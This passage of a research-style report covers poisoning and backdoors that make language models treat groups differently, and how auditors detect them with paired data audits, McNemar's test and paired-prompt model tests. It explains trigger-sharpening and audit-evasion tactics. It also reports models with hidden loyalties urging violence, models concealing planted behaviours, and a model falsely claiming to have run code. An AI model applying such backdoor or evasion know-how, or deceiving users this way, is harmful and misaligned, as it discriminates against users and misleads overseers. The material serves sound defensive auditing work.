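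They also tested a trigger that made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German. In that test, the extra clean data did match the poisoned data, since it consisted of similar questions with English answers. But even the smallest training set had at least ten times as many clean examples as the 50 to 90 poisoned ones the attack needed. In the regression model, the last term almost disappears once clean examples are plentiful, and only the number of poisoned examples matters. That may be why adding more clean examples made so little difference.

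Clean examples that strengthen a hidden condition when mixed with poisoned ones may erase it when they come afterward. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor almost disappeared.

Clarke and colleagues cite two studies in which clean data weakened the effect of poisoned data even when the two were mixed. Rando and Tramèr (2023) could not create a universal backdoor when less than about 5 percent of the human preference data was poisoned. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that subliminal learning almost stopped when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. If nothing in the prompts distinguishes one teacher's data from the other's, the clean examples contradict the poisoned ones.

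Other studies used clean data to make a trigger more precise. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to adopt a persona with only 90 poisoned examples. When they mixed in 3,000 harmless examples written by the model itself, the persona appeared only with the trigger. Without the harmless examples, the model also showed the persona when the trigger was absent.

Backdoor researchers had used a version of this idea since at least 2021, calling it "negative examples", which contain part of the trigger but keep their correct labels. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studied an attack on movie reviews whose trigger was a whole sentence. Fragments of that sentence also set off the backdoor 63.85 percent of the time. In the paper's own attack, which used negative examples, fragments set it off 8.35 percent of the time, while the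 full trigger worked about as often as before. This attack also trained a much smaller part of the model, so the negative examples may not account for the whole difference.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* that a backdoor trained with too few negative examples can activate on only part of its trigger. Their backdoor was supposed to require two words in different parts of the prompt. In one test with relatively few negative examples, one of the words alone set it off 35.11 percent of the time. More negative examples reduced these false activations but sometimes made the full trigger slightly less effective. They also warn that an attacker could use a person's language as part of the trigger, which would harm only the people who speak it.

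Developers may want the same precision for safety reasons. With inoculation prompting, the bad behavior sometimes leaks into ordinary use. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* recommends leaving the special instruction off safe examples. It finds that this greatly reduces leakage even when distinct safe examples make up only 1 percent of the data, as long as training repeats them. The reward-hacking experiment suggests a possible drawback, since a similar contrast between safe and unsafe examples made the model worse whenever the instruction was present.

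### How far the result extends

The effect seems to require moderately strong poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues didn't find it when they tested a dataset of risky financial advice. With an instruction to be malicious as the trigger, as few as 200 of those examples made at least 44 percent of the model's answers misaligned when the instruction was present. Clean data mainly stopped the misalignment from appearing without the trigger.

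Apart from the digit network, all the experiments used two small language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and none trained a model from scratch on general text. Almost all of them trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged. In nine runs that instead updated all the weights of Gemma 3 4B, the model learned to answer Michael in German every time, but in six of them it later stopped doing so completely.

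The training algorithm mattered even more. The main language-model experiments used AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. With stochastic gradient descent, which uses the same step size for every weight, Gemma never answered in German. Qwen3-8B still picked up a little of the 19th-century persona from the bird names, but showed it slightly less often with Michael (8.8 percent) than with other users (10.1 percent). These models may have trained too little, so the comparison doesn't prove that the effect depends on AdamW.

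## Auditing a dataset for attribute-dependent outputs

Suppose the bank buys 2,000 labeled loan requests from a data company and hires an auditor to check them. In one request, a woman with a modest salary and some credit card debt asks for $10,000, and the recorded decision is "reject". Several hundred requests later, a man with the same salary and debt asks for the same amount, and the decision is "approve". Either decision is reasonable for a borderline applicant, so an auditor who reads the requests one at a time has no reason to question them. The auditor has to compare the two requests to see that the decision depended on gender.

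An audit has to begin by matching the requests into their counterfactual pairs so that the two decisions in each pair can be compared. An auditor who reads only a sample will rarely see both halves of a pair. Suppose 2,000 requests form 1,000 pairs, and the decisions disagree in 40 of them. A random sample of 100 requests contains both halves of only two or three pairs on average, and the chance that it contains both halves of at least one of the 40 is about one in ten. A program that rates every example separately covers all the data but doesn't compare the decisions within each pair.

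### Finding the pairs

The auditor first lists the attributes to check and the words that signal them. Görge and colleagues build such lists by having a language model propose words for each group over several runs. A program then drops words that never occur in the text, and a person checks the most frequent remaining ones. They wanted to avoid the faults of earlier lists, one of which included "cow" and "bull" as gender words. Another covered only Judaism, Christianity and Islam, so an audit based on it could not find discrimination against Hindus.

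Görge and colleagues exclude from their word lists any word that is merely associated with a group, such as "nurse" for women. They also exclude names, since "Jordan" may be a man or a woman. These rules make sense for their purpose, which is counting how often a text mentions each group. But in a loan request, the name may be the only sign of the applicant's gender, so an auditor has to include names.

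The auditor also needs a list of proxies, which are features that tend to accompany the attribute, such as a degree from a women's college or a career break for childcare in the case of gender. A model can learn to discriminate through these even if the dataset doesn't record gender.

Next, a program replaces every word that indicates the attribute with a placeholder. "Ms. Laura Green says she needs a car" and "Mr. Anthony Green says he needs a car" both become "TITLE NAME Green says PRONOUN needs a car". The program then groups the prompts that have become identical. Masking words is easier than swapping them because "him", "his" and "her" can all become PRONOUN, without anyone having to choose a grammatical replacement.

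It is worth running the program twice, once with the proxies visible and once with them masked. Some swap tools change "women's college" as well as "she", and the two halves of those pairs match only when the proxies are masked.

Exact matching finds only pairs that differ solely in the words marking the group attribute. It misses pairs made by a rewriter that also alters unrelated words, as Tokpo and Calders' generator did. The auditor can also look for near matches, but loan requests all resemble one another, and two that differ only in a salary of $24,000 or $42,000 are not a pair. Numbers should therefore match exactly even if the wording doesn't.

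An attacker who expects this audit could reword one half of every pair. That would make the pairs harder to find but also less efficient as training data.

### Comparing the outputs

If the outputs are labels, a program can compare them directly. Written answers need a judge, either a person or a language model, to decide whether the two answers match in substance. The judge should see both answers side by side, in random order and with names and pronouns masked, to reduce the influence of the judge's own expectations about men and women. The judge should also choose the answer that serves the user better, because the statistical test depends on which group each disagreement favors.

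Two answers to the same prompt can also differ in substance, so the auditor needs a baseline. If the judge finds a difference in 10 percent of pairs of answers to the same prompt and in 25 percent of counterfactual pairs, only the extra 15 percentage points suggest that the attribute matters.

The auditor should also check the judge against human labels. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, did this for a model that judged whether a chatbot was encouraging extreme acts on behalf of a particular politician. The judge's labels matched the human labels on 45 of 50 conversations, and all five errors were false alarms. A judge of financial advice might make different errors, so the auditor can't rely on this figure.

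### Testing the imbalance

Each pair in the bank's data has one half from group A and one from group B. The table sorts the 1,000 pairs by the decision for each half.

| | B approved | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A approved | 666 | 34 |
| A rejected | 6 | 294 |

The data company approved 70.0 percent of the requests from group A and 67.2 percent of those from group B. An auditor who ignores the pairing would compare these two percentages, using the overall approval rate of 68.6 percent to estimate how much they vary by chance:

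z = (0.700 − 0.672) / √(2 × 0.686 × 0.314 / 1,000) ≈ 1.35

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18 percent of the time, so this test doesn't flag the data. The single-feature z-test, which gives 0.95, doesn't flag it either.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the pairs that disagree. If the group makes no difference, each disagreement is as likely to favor A as B, like a coin toss. With b disagreements in favor of A and c in favor of B, the test statistic is

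(b − c)² / (b + c) = (34 − 6)² / (34 + 6) = 19.6

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time, and a value of 19.6 or more about once in 100,000.

The two tests give different results because the decisions within a pair usually match. The correlation between the paired decisions is about 0.91, which makes pairs about 11 times as efficient as unmatched requests. The unpaired test would need almost 11,000 requests from each group to get an equally strong result from the same approval rates.

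A result this far beyond chance doesn't mean the effect is large. Group A received 28 more approvals per 1,000 requests, and the auditor should report that figure alongside the test. The test has little power when there are few disagreements. Even if all of them favor A, there must be at least six for the result to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The test also assumes the pairs are independent. If the data company made 50 pairs from one request by changing only the names, they count as closer to one pair than to 50.

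If the company copied each decision onto the swapped request, there should be no disagreements. Even one is then enough reason for the auditor to ask for an explanation, without running a statistical test.

### When only a combination matters

McNemar's statistic is zero if 20 disagreements favor A and 20 favor B. This could mean that the loan officers were inconsistent, or that the data favor each group under different conditions. The next table shows 200 pairs in which the effect of gender depends on the purpose of the loan.

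| Purpose | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Home repair | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Total | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 |

The approval rate is 60 percent for both men and women, and for both car loans and repair loans, so testing gender alone or purpose alone gives a statistic of zero. If every disagreement over a car loan favors the man and every disagreement over a repair loan favors the woman, with 40 of each, McNemar's test gives zero on all the pairs but 40 on the car loans alone. The auditor should therefore count the disagreements (80 of 200 pairs here) before testing their direction, then repeat the test within each loan category.

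Gardner and colleagues have a formal description of data like these. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature says anything about the label. For two labels, this means that

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ

and all the information is in how the features combine. They want tests of language understanding to work this way, but the same property is convenient for someone who wants to hide discrimination. The BadFair backdoor comes close to it, because the model's error depends on the trigger and the group together.

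An auditor can treat a combination of features as one feature. Gardner and colleagues did this for a grammar task in which a program must work out that "with forks" describes the eating in "We ate spaghetti with forks", but "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". They tested each combination of verb and preposition, and many were statistically significant or close to it.

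Testing every pair of the 28,000 words in SNLI would mean 392 million tests. But the auditor already knows which attributes to check, and pairing each word with each of two genders requires only 56,000.

Testing so many combinations would still produce hundreds of false alarms at an ordinary cutoff. The usual correction, which Gardner and colleagues applied to single words, divides the significance level by the number of tests. If the bank rejects 40 percent of requests overall and the auditor starts from a level of 1 percent, a combination has to appear in at least 17 requests, all of them rejected, to count as suspicious. The auditor would miss a trigger that appears in 15 poisoned requests, or one that isn't a single word, such as a writing style. Where twins exist, comparing them avoids this limit, because the auditor can see a disagreement without having guessed what else triggered it.

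### Sorting the disagreements and merging the data

For each flagged pair, the auditor decides whether something justifies the difference, as with the medical answers about abdominal pain. If the data company blames a matching error, the auditor can check that claim against the text. The auditor reports the pairs whose answers differ without good reason and those whose answers match but should differ.

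The auditor then repeats the procedure on the merged dataset that the bank will use for training. One supplier may have sent the rejected applications from women and another the approved applications from men, so that neither file contains any pairs. Harmless examples from another source can also strengthen a hidden condition that the model would barely learn from the poisoned file alone.

Merging can also damage data built in good faith. Developers often remove near-duplicates before training, and the deduplication program may treat an original and its swapped copy as duplicates. If it keeps the first one it finds and the originals come first, it deletes the swapped copies and undoes the augmentation.

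### Datasets without pairs

Ordinary loan records contain few pairs of requests that differ only in the group attribute. The auditor could write the missing request in each pair, but the dataset has no decision for it. The auditor therefore has to compare groups while controlling for the content of the requests.

In the bank's original records, 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women received loans. Suppose 75 of the men and 25 of the women had high salaries, and the bank approved every high-salary applicant and one in five of the others. That gives 75 + 5 = 80 approvals for men and 25 + 15 = 40 for women. Within each salary group, the bank approved men and women at the same rate, so salary accounts for the whole gap. If the records include more features, the auditor can fit a regression model that includes salary, debts, loan amount and gender, and check whether gender still helps predict the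 decision. For a chatbot's training data, the auditor can compare the answers different groups received to questions on the same topic and of similar difficulty.

This method can control only for what the records contain. If loan officers also saw credit histories that aren't in the data, a gap may have an innocent explanation that the auditor can't see, or a real bias may be hidden because the women had better histories. Controlling for too much can also hide discrimination. An auditor who controls for career breaks will find no discrimination by a bank that rejects everyone who has taken one, even if nearly all of those people are women. The method is much less precise than a comparison of pairs, and it will probably miss a condition that affects only a few dozen requests.

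### How well data screening works

Recent studies of data screening mostly test other kinds of checks. The pipeline by Görge and colleagues looks for two problems, unequal representation and explicit stereotypes. It measures the first with

DR = ½ Σ |cᵢ/C − 1/M|

where cᵢ is the number of words that refer to group i, C is the total for all groups and M is the number of groups. A score of zero means that the text mentions every group equally often. Like other counts of group mentions, it can't tell the repaired loan data from the version that rejects every woman.

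To find stereotypes, the pipeline uses a language model to flag suspicious sentences and scores how strongly the wording expresses a stereotype. It then removes the highest-scoring sentences. It examines only sentences that contain a word from its lists, and each one separately, so Görge and colleagues expect it to miss "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers". The pipeline was not built for data like the bank's. Görge and colleagues mention biased labels as a type of data bias but consider them less important for text without labels. Even on the pipeline's own task, cleaner data did not consistently improve scores on bias benchmarks.

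Software for measuring fairness doesn't fill this gap. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) describes an open-source package with many bias measures, but these work on a model's internal representations, its word probabilities or the text it generates, so a developer can use them only once there is a model to test.

Lamerton and Roger tested using a language model to review training data. They had trained chatbots to covertly serve someone's interests while otherwise behaving normally, which they called a "secret loyalty". When a user held extreme views that would benefit a certain politician, the chatbot encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. The training data also included conversations in which equally extreme users favored other politicians and the chatbot refused. The politician's name thus worked much like the attribute in a different-output pair.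 A version trained without any refusals misbehaved in 19 of 100 test conversations about other politicians, compared with none for the version trained with them.

They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, then asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to rate 100 random conversations from each mixture by how concerning they were. The table shows how many got the highest rating.

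| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations with the highest rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Lamerton and Roger argue that even one correct flag is enough to start an investigation, and they call this kind of monitoring "a primary line of defence". The numbers are very small, though, and the last row is based on a single conversation. Lamerton and Roger don't report how many poisoned conversations the monitor missed. If the samples matched the mixtures, they contained about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them. It also gave that rating to two harmless conversations in each sample. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce roughly 20,000 false alarms.

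The monitor also had an easier task than the bank's auditor, since a chatbot urging someone to commit violence is alarming on its own and a rejected loan request isn't. These results are therefore weak evidence of whether the same monitor would notice different-output pairs.

In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write that data auditing "remains significantly underdeveloped". They illustrate this using Souly and colleagues' finding that about 250 poisoned documents, or some 287,000 tokens (words or parts of words), were enough to create a backdoor. If a developer trains a very large model on 100 trillion tokens and filters out 99.9 percent of poisoned text, an attacker has to supply a thousand times as much, 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029 percent of the training data.

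This calculation assumes that the filter never discards harmless text. If it discarded 1 percent of the harmless text, the developer would lose a trillion harmless tokens. Only about one in 3,500 of the discarded tokens would be poisoned, and there would be too many to check by hand. Banerjee and Aarne therefore list false alarms from large-scale filters among the main open problems.

They think searching for the data behind a specific bad behavior is more tractable, though they list this as an open problem too. An audit for attribute-dependent outputs is one such search. The auditor needs only a list of attributes and a way to compare outputs, not a general theory of what poisoned data looks like.

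The comparison works only if the difference is visible in the outputs. In the experiment that taught a chatbot to answer Michael in German, the poisoned and clean outputs were all plain lists of numbers, so a judge comparing their substance would have called them equivalent. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects this kind of hidden signal. More generally, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

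### Records that make an audit easier

Auditors could skip much of the matching and guessing if the dataset's creators had recorded what they did. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every change to a dataset, the address and date of each source, and the model that generated each synthetic example. For augmented data, it also helps to record which examples form a pair and how the second output was produced.

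| Record | Example | How an auditor uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Supplier, file and date | To find everything else from the source of a flagged pair |
| Pair number | Request 412, original and copy | To match the two halves without masking |
| Swap tool | Program, version and word list | To find other pairs with the same error |
| Output rule | "Copy the original decision" | To tell which disagreements break the rule |
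| Order of mixing | Share of each source, training stage, removal of duplicates | To reconstruct what the model saw, and when |

The output rule may be the most useful of these and takes one line to write. If the data company said it copied every decision, the 40 disagreements in the bank's data contradict that, and the auditor can ask about each one without first showing that they are unlikely to be due to chance. If the rule is that two loan officers judged the halves separately, some disagreement is normal and the auditor needs McNemar's test. The order of mixing matters because clean data that comes last can weaken a backdoor.

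A dishonest supplier can falsify these records or leave them out, so the auditor should match the prompts independently and compare the results with the pair numbers. Storage that prevents changes makes it harder to rewrite the records after an investigation begins. Banerjee and Aarne admit that such measures slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

They also suggest planting known bad examples to see whether a filter catches them, which works for pairs too. The auditor adds, say, 50 pairs with conflicting decisions to a copy of the dataset and runs the audit on it. If the audit finds 45 of them, it probably misses about a tenth of similar pairs. The planted pairs should resemble what an attacker might make, including some with reworded halves, or the estimated miss rate will be too low.

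### What European law requires and permits

The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including many systems for assessing credit. Article 10 sets rules for the data used to develop such systems. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, harm people's health and safety or damage their fundamental rights. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The same paragraph covers the origin of the data and steps such as labeling, cleaning and enrichment, which seem to include counterfactual data augmentation.

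The article doesn't prescribe a method, so a developer could count men and women, find equal numbers and claim to have examined the data for bias. Görge and colleagues complain that official standards offer little concrete guidance for unstructured text. The duty is also not yet in force for the bank, because lawmakers postponed the rules for credit scoring and similar uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

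To check real loan records for racial bias, a bank has to know the applicants' race. European data protection law generally forbids using data about race, which it classes as a "special category" of personal data, along with religion, health and political opinions. Gender and age aren't special categories, although the ordinary privacy rules still apply to them. A bank that complies by never recording race can't easily find out whether it discriminates by race. Guessing race from names doesn't solve the problem, because the guesses are also information about race and are often wrong.

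Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) discusses that provision in the context of a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader permission in a new Article 4a. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

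Article 4a also covers developers of other AI systems and organizations that only use them, so a bank that bought its model from someone else can now rely on the article. According to the regulation, bias can arise from how an organization uses a system as well as from how the developer built it. The article permits these additional groups to check for bias but doesn't require them to.

Anyone who relies on the permission has to meet six conditions:

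- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
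- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

Comparing pairs of invented applicants requires no information about any real person's race, so under the condition on synthetic data, a bank that can answer its question this way probably can't claim to need the real data. The bank would need real records to check whether its past decisions favored one group or whether a proxy, such as the applicant's district, disadvantages a group, and it would have to document why invented pairs aren't enough.

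The ban on access by other parties may prevent an independent auditor from seeing the race labels, depending on whether an auditor working for the bank counts as another party. Article 4a also doesn't appear to cover the data company if it only sells data and neither develops nor uses an AI system, even though it may be the only party that could compare every request with its twin before the data reach the bank.

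The deletion rule also limits repeat audits. A bank that corrects a bias in its data and then deletes the race labels can't use them to check the next version of the dataset, so it may have to collect them again. According to National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies recommended in a January 2026 joint opinion on the draft changes that the use of sensitive data be allowed only when strictly necessary, within a clearly defined scope and with strong safeguards. Their caution is reasonable, since someone could use a list of loan applicants by race to discriminate against them.

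## Testing the trained model with paired prompts

A bank that buys a finished model may never see the training data, but it can send the model both versions of a loan request and compare the answers. The test is also useful to a developer who has audited the data, because a model can fail to learn a pattern in its data or learn one that the audit missed.

### Running a paired test

The tester writes a counterfactual pair and sends each version to the model in a separate conversation. One answer to each version isn't enough, because a chatbot's answers are partly random. Suppose a model approves a borderline request 60 percent of the time, whether the sender is a man or a woman. Single answers to the two versions will then disagree in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 percent of pairs, even without discrimination. With 20 answers to each version, the tester can compare approval rates. For written advice,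 the tester compares the substance, quality and tone of the answers, and how often the model refuses to help.

Models also react to edits unrelated to the attribute. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed its answer to 14.1 percent. A tester who ran only the gender swap might report that gender alters one answer in seven, without knowing that a harmless paraphrase alters almost as many.

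Yang and colleagues recommend paraphrasing each prompt, changing about as much text as the swap does, and checking whether the swap has a larger effect than the paraphrase. When they reanalyzed an earlier study of medical decisions this way, only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect. The method still found clear gender bias in a test that involved sorting biographies by occupation. It works best with the model's probabilities rather than its answers, because a drop from 95 to 85 percent in the probability of "yes" doesn't change the answer.

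Comparing the number of changed answers isn't enough, however. If paraphrases help as many applicants as they hurt, while nearly every change after a gender swap hurts women, the two totals could be equal and the model would still be discriminating. To detect this, Yang and colleagues also fit a regression,

Δ = β·d + ε

where Δ is the change in the model's output, d is +1 or −1 depending on the direction of the swap, and ε is noise. If the changes favor neither group, β is close to zero.

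### Yes-or-no decisions about invented people

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) introduced DiscrimEval, an early test of this kind for chatbots, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model draft questions about decisions such as whether to approve a mortgage or grant parole, and kept 70 in which "yes" was the better outcome for the person concerned. They then filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 prompts.

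The test uses the model's probability of answering "yes", which avoids the need to sample repeated answers. Tamkin and colleagues converted this probability to log-odds and used a regression to estimate how much each attribute changed the log-odds relative to those for a 60-year-old white man. An increase of 1.0 in the log-odds would raise a 50 percent chance of approval to 73 percent.

The model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2.0, favored women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavored people over 60. Race and gender had smaller effects when only a name indicated them. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, put the advantage for women at about 0.3, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 57 percent.

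Some added instructions reduced the differences considerably. When the prompt stated that considering protected characteristics was illegal, the average score was about 0.15, and the decisions still correlated at about 92 percent with the original ones.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but one limitation of the analysis still matters. The prompts covered every combination of age, race and gender, but the regression estimated each attribute's effect separately. A penalty that applied only to older women would have appeared as a weaker penalty on all women and all older people.

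### Chatbots that know the user's name

Most people use chatbots for their own tasks rather than to judge others, so Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT treats users differently depending on their names, which it can store and use in later chats. They took the first messages of real conversations, had six OpenAI models answer each one as if it came from users with different names, and used GPT-4o to compare the answers.

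One prompt asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting education to a woman and engineering to a man fits a stereotype, but it can also happen by chance. Let a be the probability that a woman gets the education answer and b the probability that a man does. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes:

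a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b

If both probabilities are 0.5, a quarter of the pairs fit the stereotype and another quarter reverse it, so the net rate is zero. If women get the education answer 60 percent of the time and men 40 percent, the net rate is 20 percent.

For the newer models, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent on a random sample of chats and below 1 percent on every task. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate exceeded 2 percent when it was asked to write a story. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences between groups in answer quality.

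The rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's custom instructions. A tester should therefore put the name wherever the real product stores it.

They also compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that it made the bias 3 to 12 times smaller. Demir and colleagues found that it increased bias, but in a small model that they had already made even-handed. The two studies also measured bias differently.

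GPT-4o's reliability as a judge depended on the attribute. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white users. In early trials, Eloundou and colleagues told it which answer had gone to which group, and it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they switched the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem.

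Changing a name also leaves the rest of the message unchanged. If women and men tend to write differently or ask about different things, and the chatbot responds to those differences, this test won't detect it.

### Differences in released models

Users can reveal much more about themselves than a first name. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short user profile before multiple-choice questions. According to Eloundou and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 answered less accurately when the profile described someone with less education or weaker English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report that models were condescending toward marginalized groups and mocked their speech. The researchers didn't measure how this affects real users.

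In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike reported that mentioning certain groups and regions affected the quality of code written by DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company. The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied the description of the customer in 121 ways, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

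When the prompt didn't say who or what the code was for, 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's code had security vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent did. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the task in detail in its reasoning before refusing.

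The refusals are much better evidence than the Tibet figure. Each description produced only 250 answers, so the Tibet figure of 27.2 percent has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and among 121 descriptions a few will look bad by chance. Several politically sensitive descriptions had similar effects, which supports the Tibet result. An AI judge rated the code, and its labels were 91 percent accurate on 85 answers that a person had also rated.

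None of these differences shows that anyone intended them or poisoned the data. CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values may have given words like "Uyghurs" negative associations that then affected unrelated tasks. Tamkin and colleagues similarly speculate that Claude 2.0 favored some groups because training against racism and sexism went further than intended.

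### The cost of not knowing the attribute

CrowdStrike could guess which groups to test. An auditor who has no such lead faces a much larger search.

Suppose 300 pairs on one task show no difference between men and women. If the model treated a share p of such pairs differently, the probability of finding none would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.01. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is at most about 1 percent, at least for prompts like the ones in the test.

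*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal guarantee of this general type. Demir and colleagues describe it as a high-confidence bound on the probability that a bias detector finds no bias in a model's responses to counterfactual prompts. A model can therefore pass even if it has a bias the detector misses.

Suppose the auditor wants to check 20 attributes with five values each. Five values form ten pairs, so there are 200 possible swaps. Testing each swap on 50 tasks makes 10,000 combinations, and at 300 pairs per combination, the audit needs 3 million pairs. Five versions of a prompt, one for each value, provide all ten pairs, so 1.5 million prompts are enough. But if the model answers each prompt 20 times, the auditor has to compare 30 million answers.

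The cost depends heavily on how small a difference the auditor wants to rule out.

| What the auditor wants to rule out | Pairs per combination | Pairs in total |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in half of all pairs | 5 | 50,000 |
| Differences in 10% of pairs | 29 | 290,000 |
| Differences in 1% of pairs | 300 | 3 million |
| The same, with 95% confidence in all 10,000 results together | 1,215 | About 12 million |
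| One extra point, when 14% of answers change after any edit | About 6,500 | 65 million |

The fourth row includes the usual correction for running many tests. The last row uses roughly the noise level in Yang and colleagues' medical questions. It assumes that swaps and paraphrases change the same share of answers in the test, and it leaves out the paraphrased prompts.

An auditor can save money by first testing a few pairs for every combination of attribute and task, then running longer tests only for the most important attributes and tasks. The first round would catch a model that rejects nearly all women.

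### Finding out what to test

Researchers have also looked for ways to find a hidden behavior without trying every combination. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools for doing this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They had trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and not to admit it.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by using another model to write many varied text openings for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that examine a model's internal activations helped less. One tool meant to make the models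 more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the models reported faults they didn't have. On the hardest models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent.

One of the 14 behaviors closely resembles discrimination by group. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and normal feedback to everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, but it did much better with a tool that has the model write the user's messages as well as its own. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, probably because its training conversations had included such people. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies, which is a simple paired test. It identified the behavior in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another, though neither model had the strongest training against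 confessing.

For an auditor with no list of attributes, this is probably the most promising result, because the attribute to test came from the model itself. But Sheshadri and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. Every model had a planted behavior, and the agent wasn't penalized for nine wrong guesses, so the results don't show how often it would flag a harmless model.

### Light fine-tuning

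A model that already has a hidden behavior may learn to show it openly faster than one that doesn't. Kane, Jiao and colleagues developed a test based on this idea in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026).

The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behavior, then trains copies of the model on them. In one copy, all the weights of a small adapter can change. In the others, only a random fraction can, usually between 3 and 25 percent. The auditor then calculates

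recovered share = (behavior score with limited training) / (behavior score with full training)

and compares the result with that of a control, which can be a similar model without the behavior or the same model trained on an unrelated behavior. A much higher share than the control's suggests that the behavior was already there.

Kane and colleagues first tested five small models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten methods of provoking the behavior with prompts couldn't distinguish these models from normal ones, but light fine-tuning distinguished all five. The researchers then tried all five behaviors on each model without normal models for comparison, and fine-tuning identified the right behavior in four models. Fine-tuning also separated seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from, though the researchers had chosen models that showed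 their behavior clearly.

The method also worked on faults that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. With 5 percent of the adapter weights trainable, the recovered share for this behavior was 0.64. It was 0.00 for recommending hard drugs and for lashing out at users, two behaviors that an earlier large search had not found in the model.

Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a behavior or raises a false alarm. The best fraction of weights also varies from case to case, so an auditor has to try several. Choosing the most striking result afterward would make false alarms more likely.

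They didn't test discrimination either. An auditor who suspects that a model gives some users vague financial advice could train copies of it on examples of vague advice that mention no group. If the copies learned unusually quickly, the auditor would have a reason to investigate. But the method doesn't reveal what triggers a behavior, so the auditor would still need paired prompts to find out who gets the vague advice.

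### Finding the affected task

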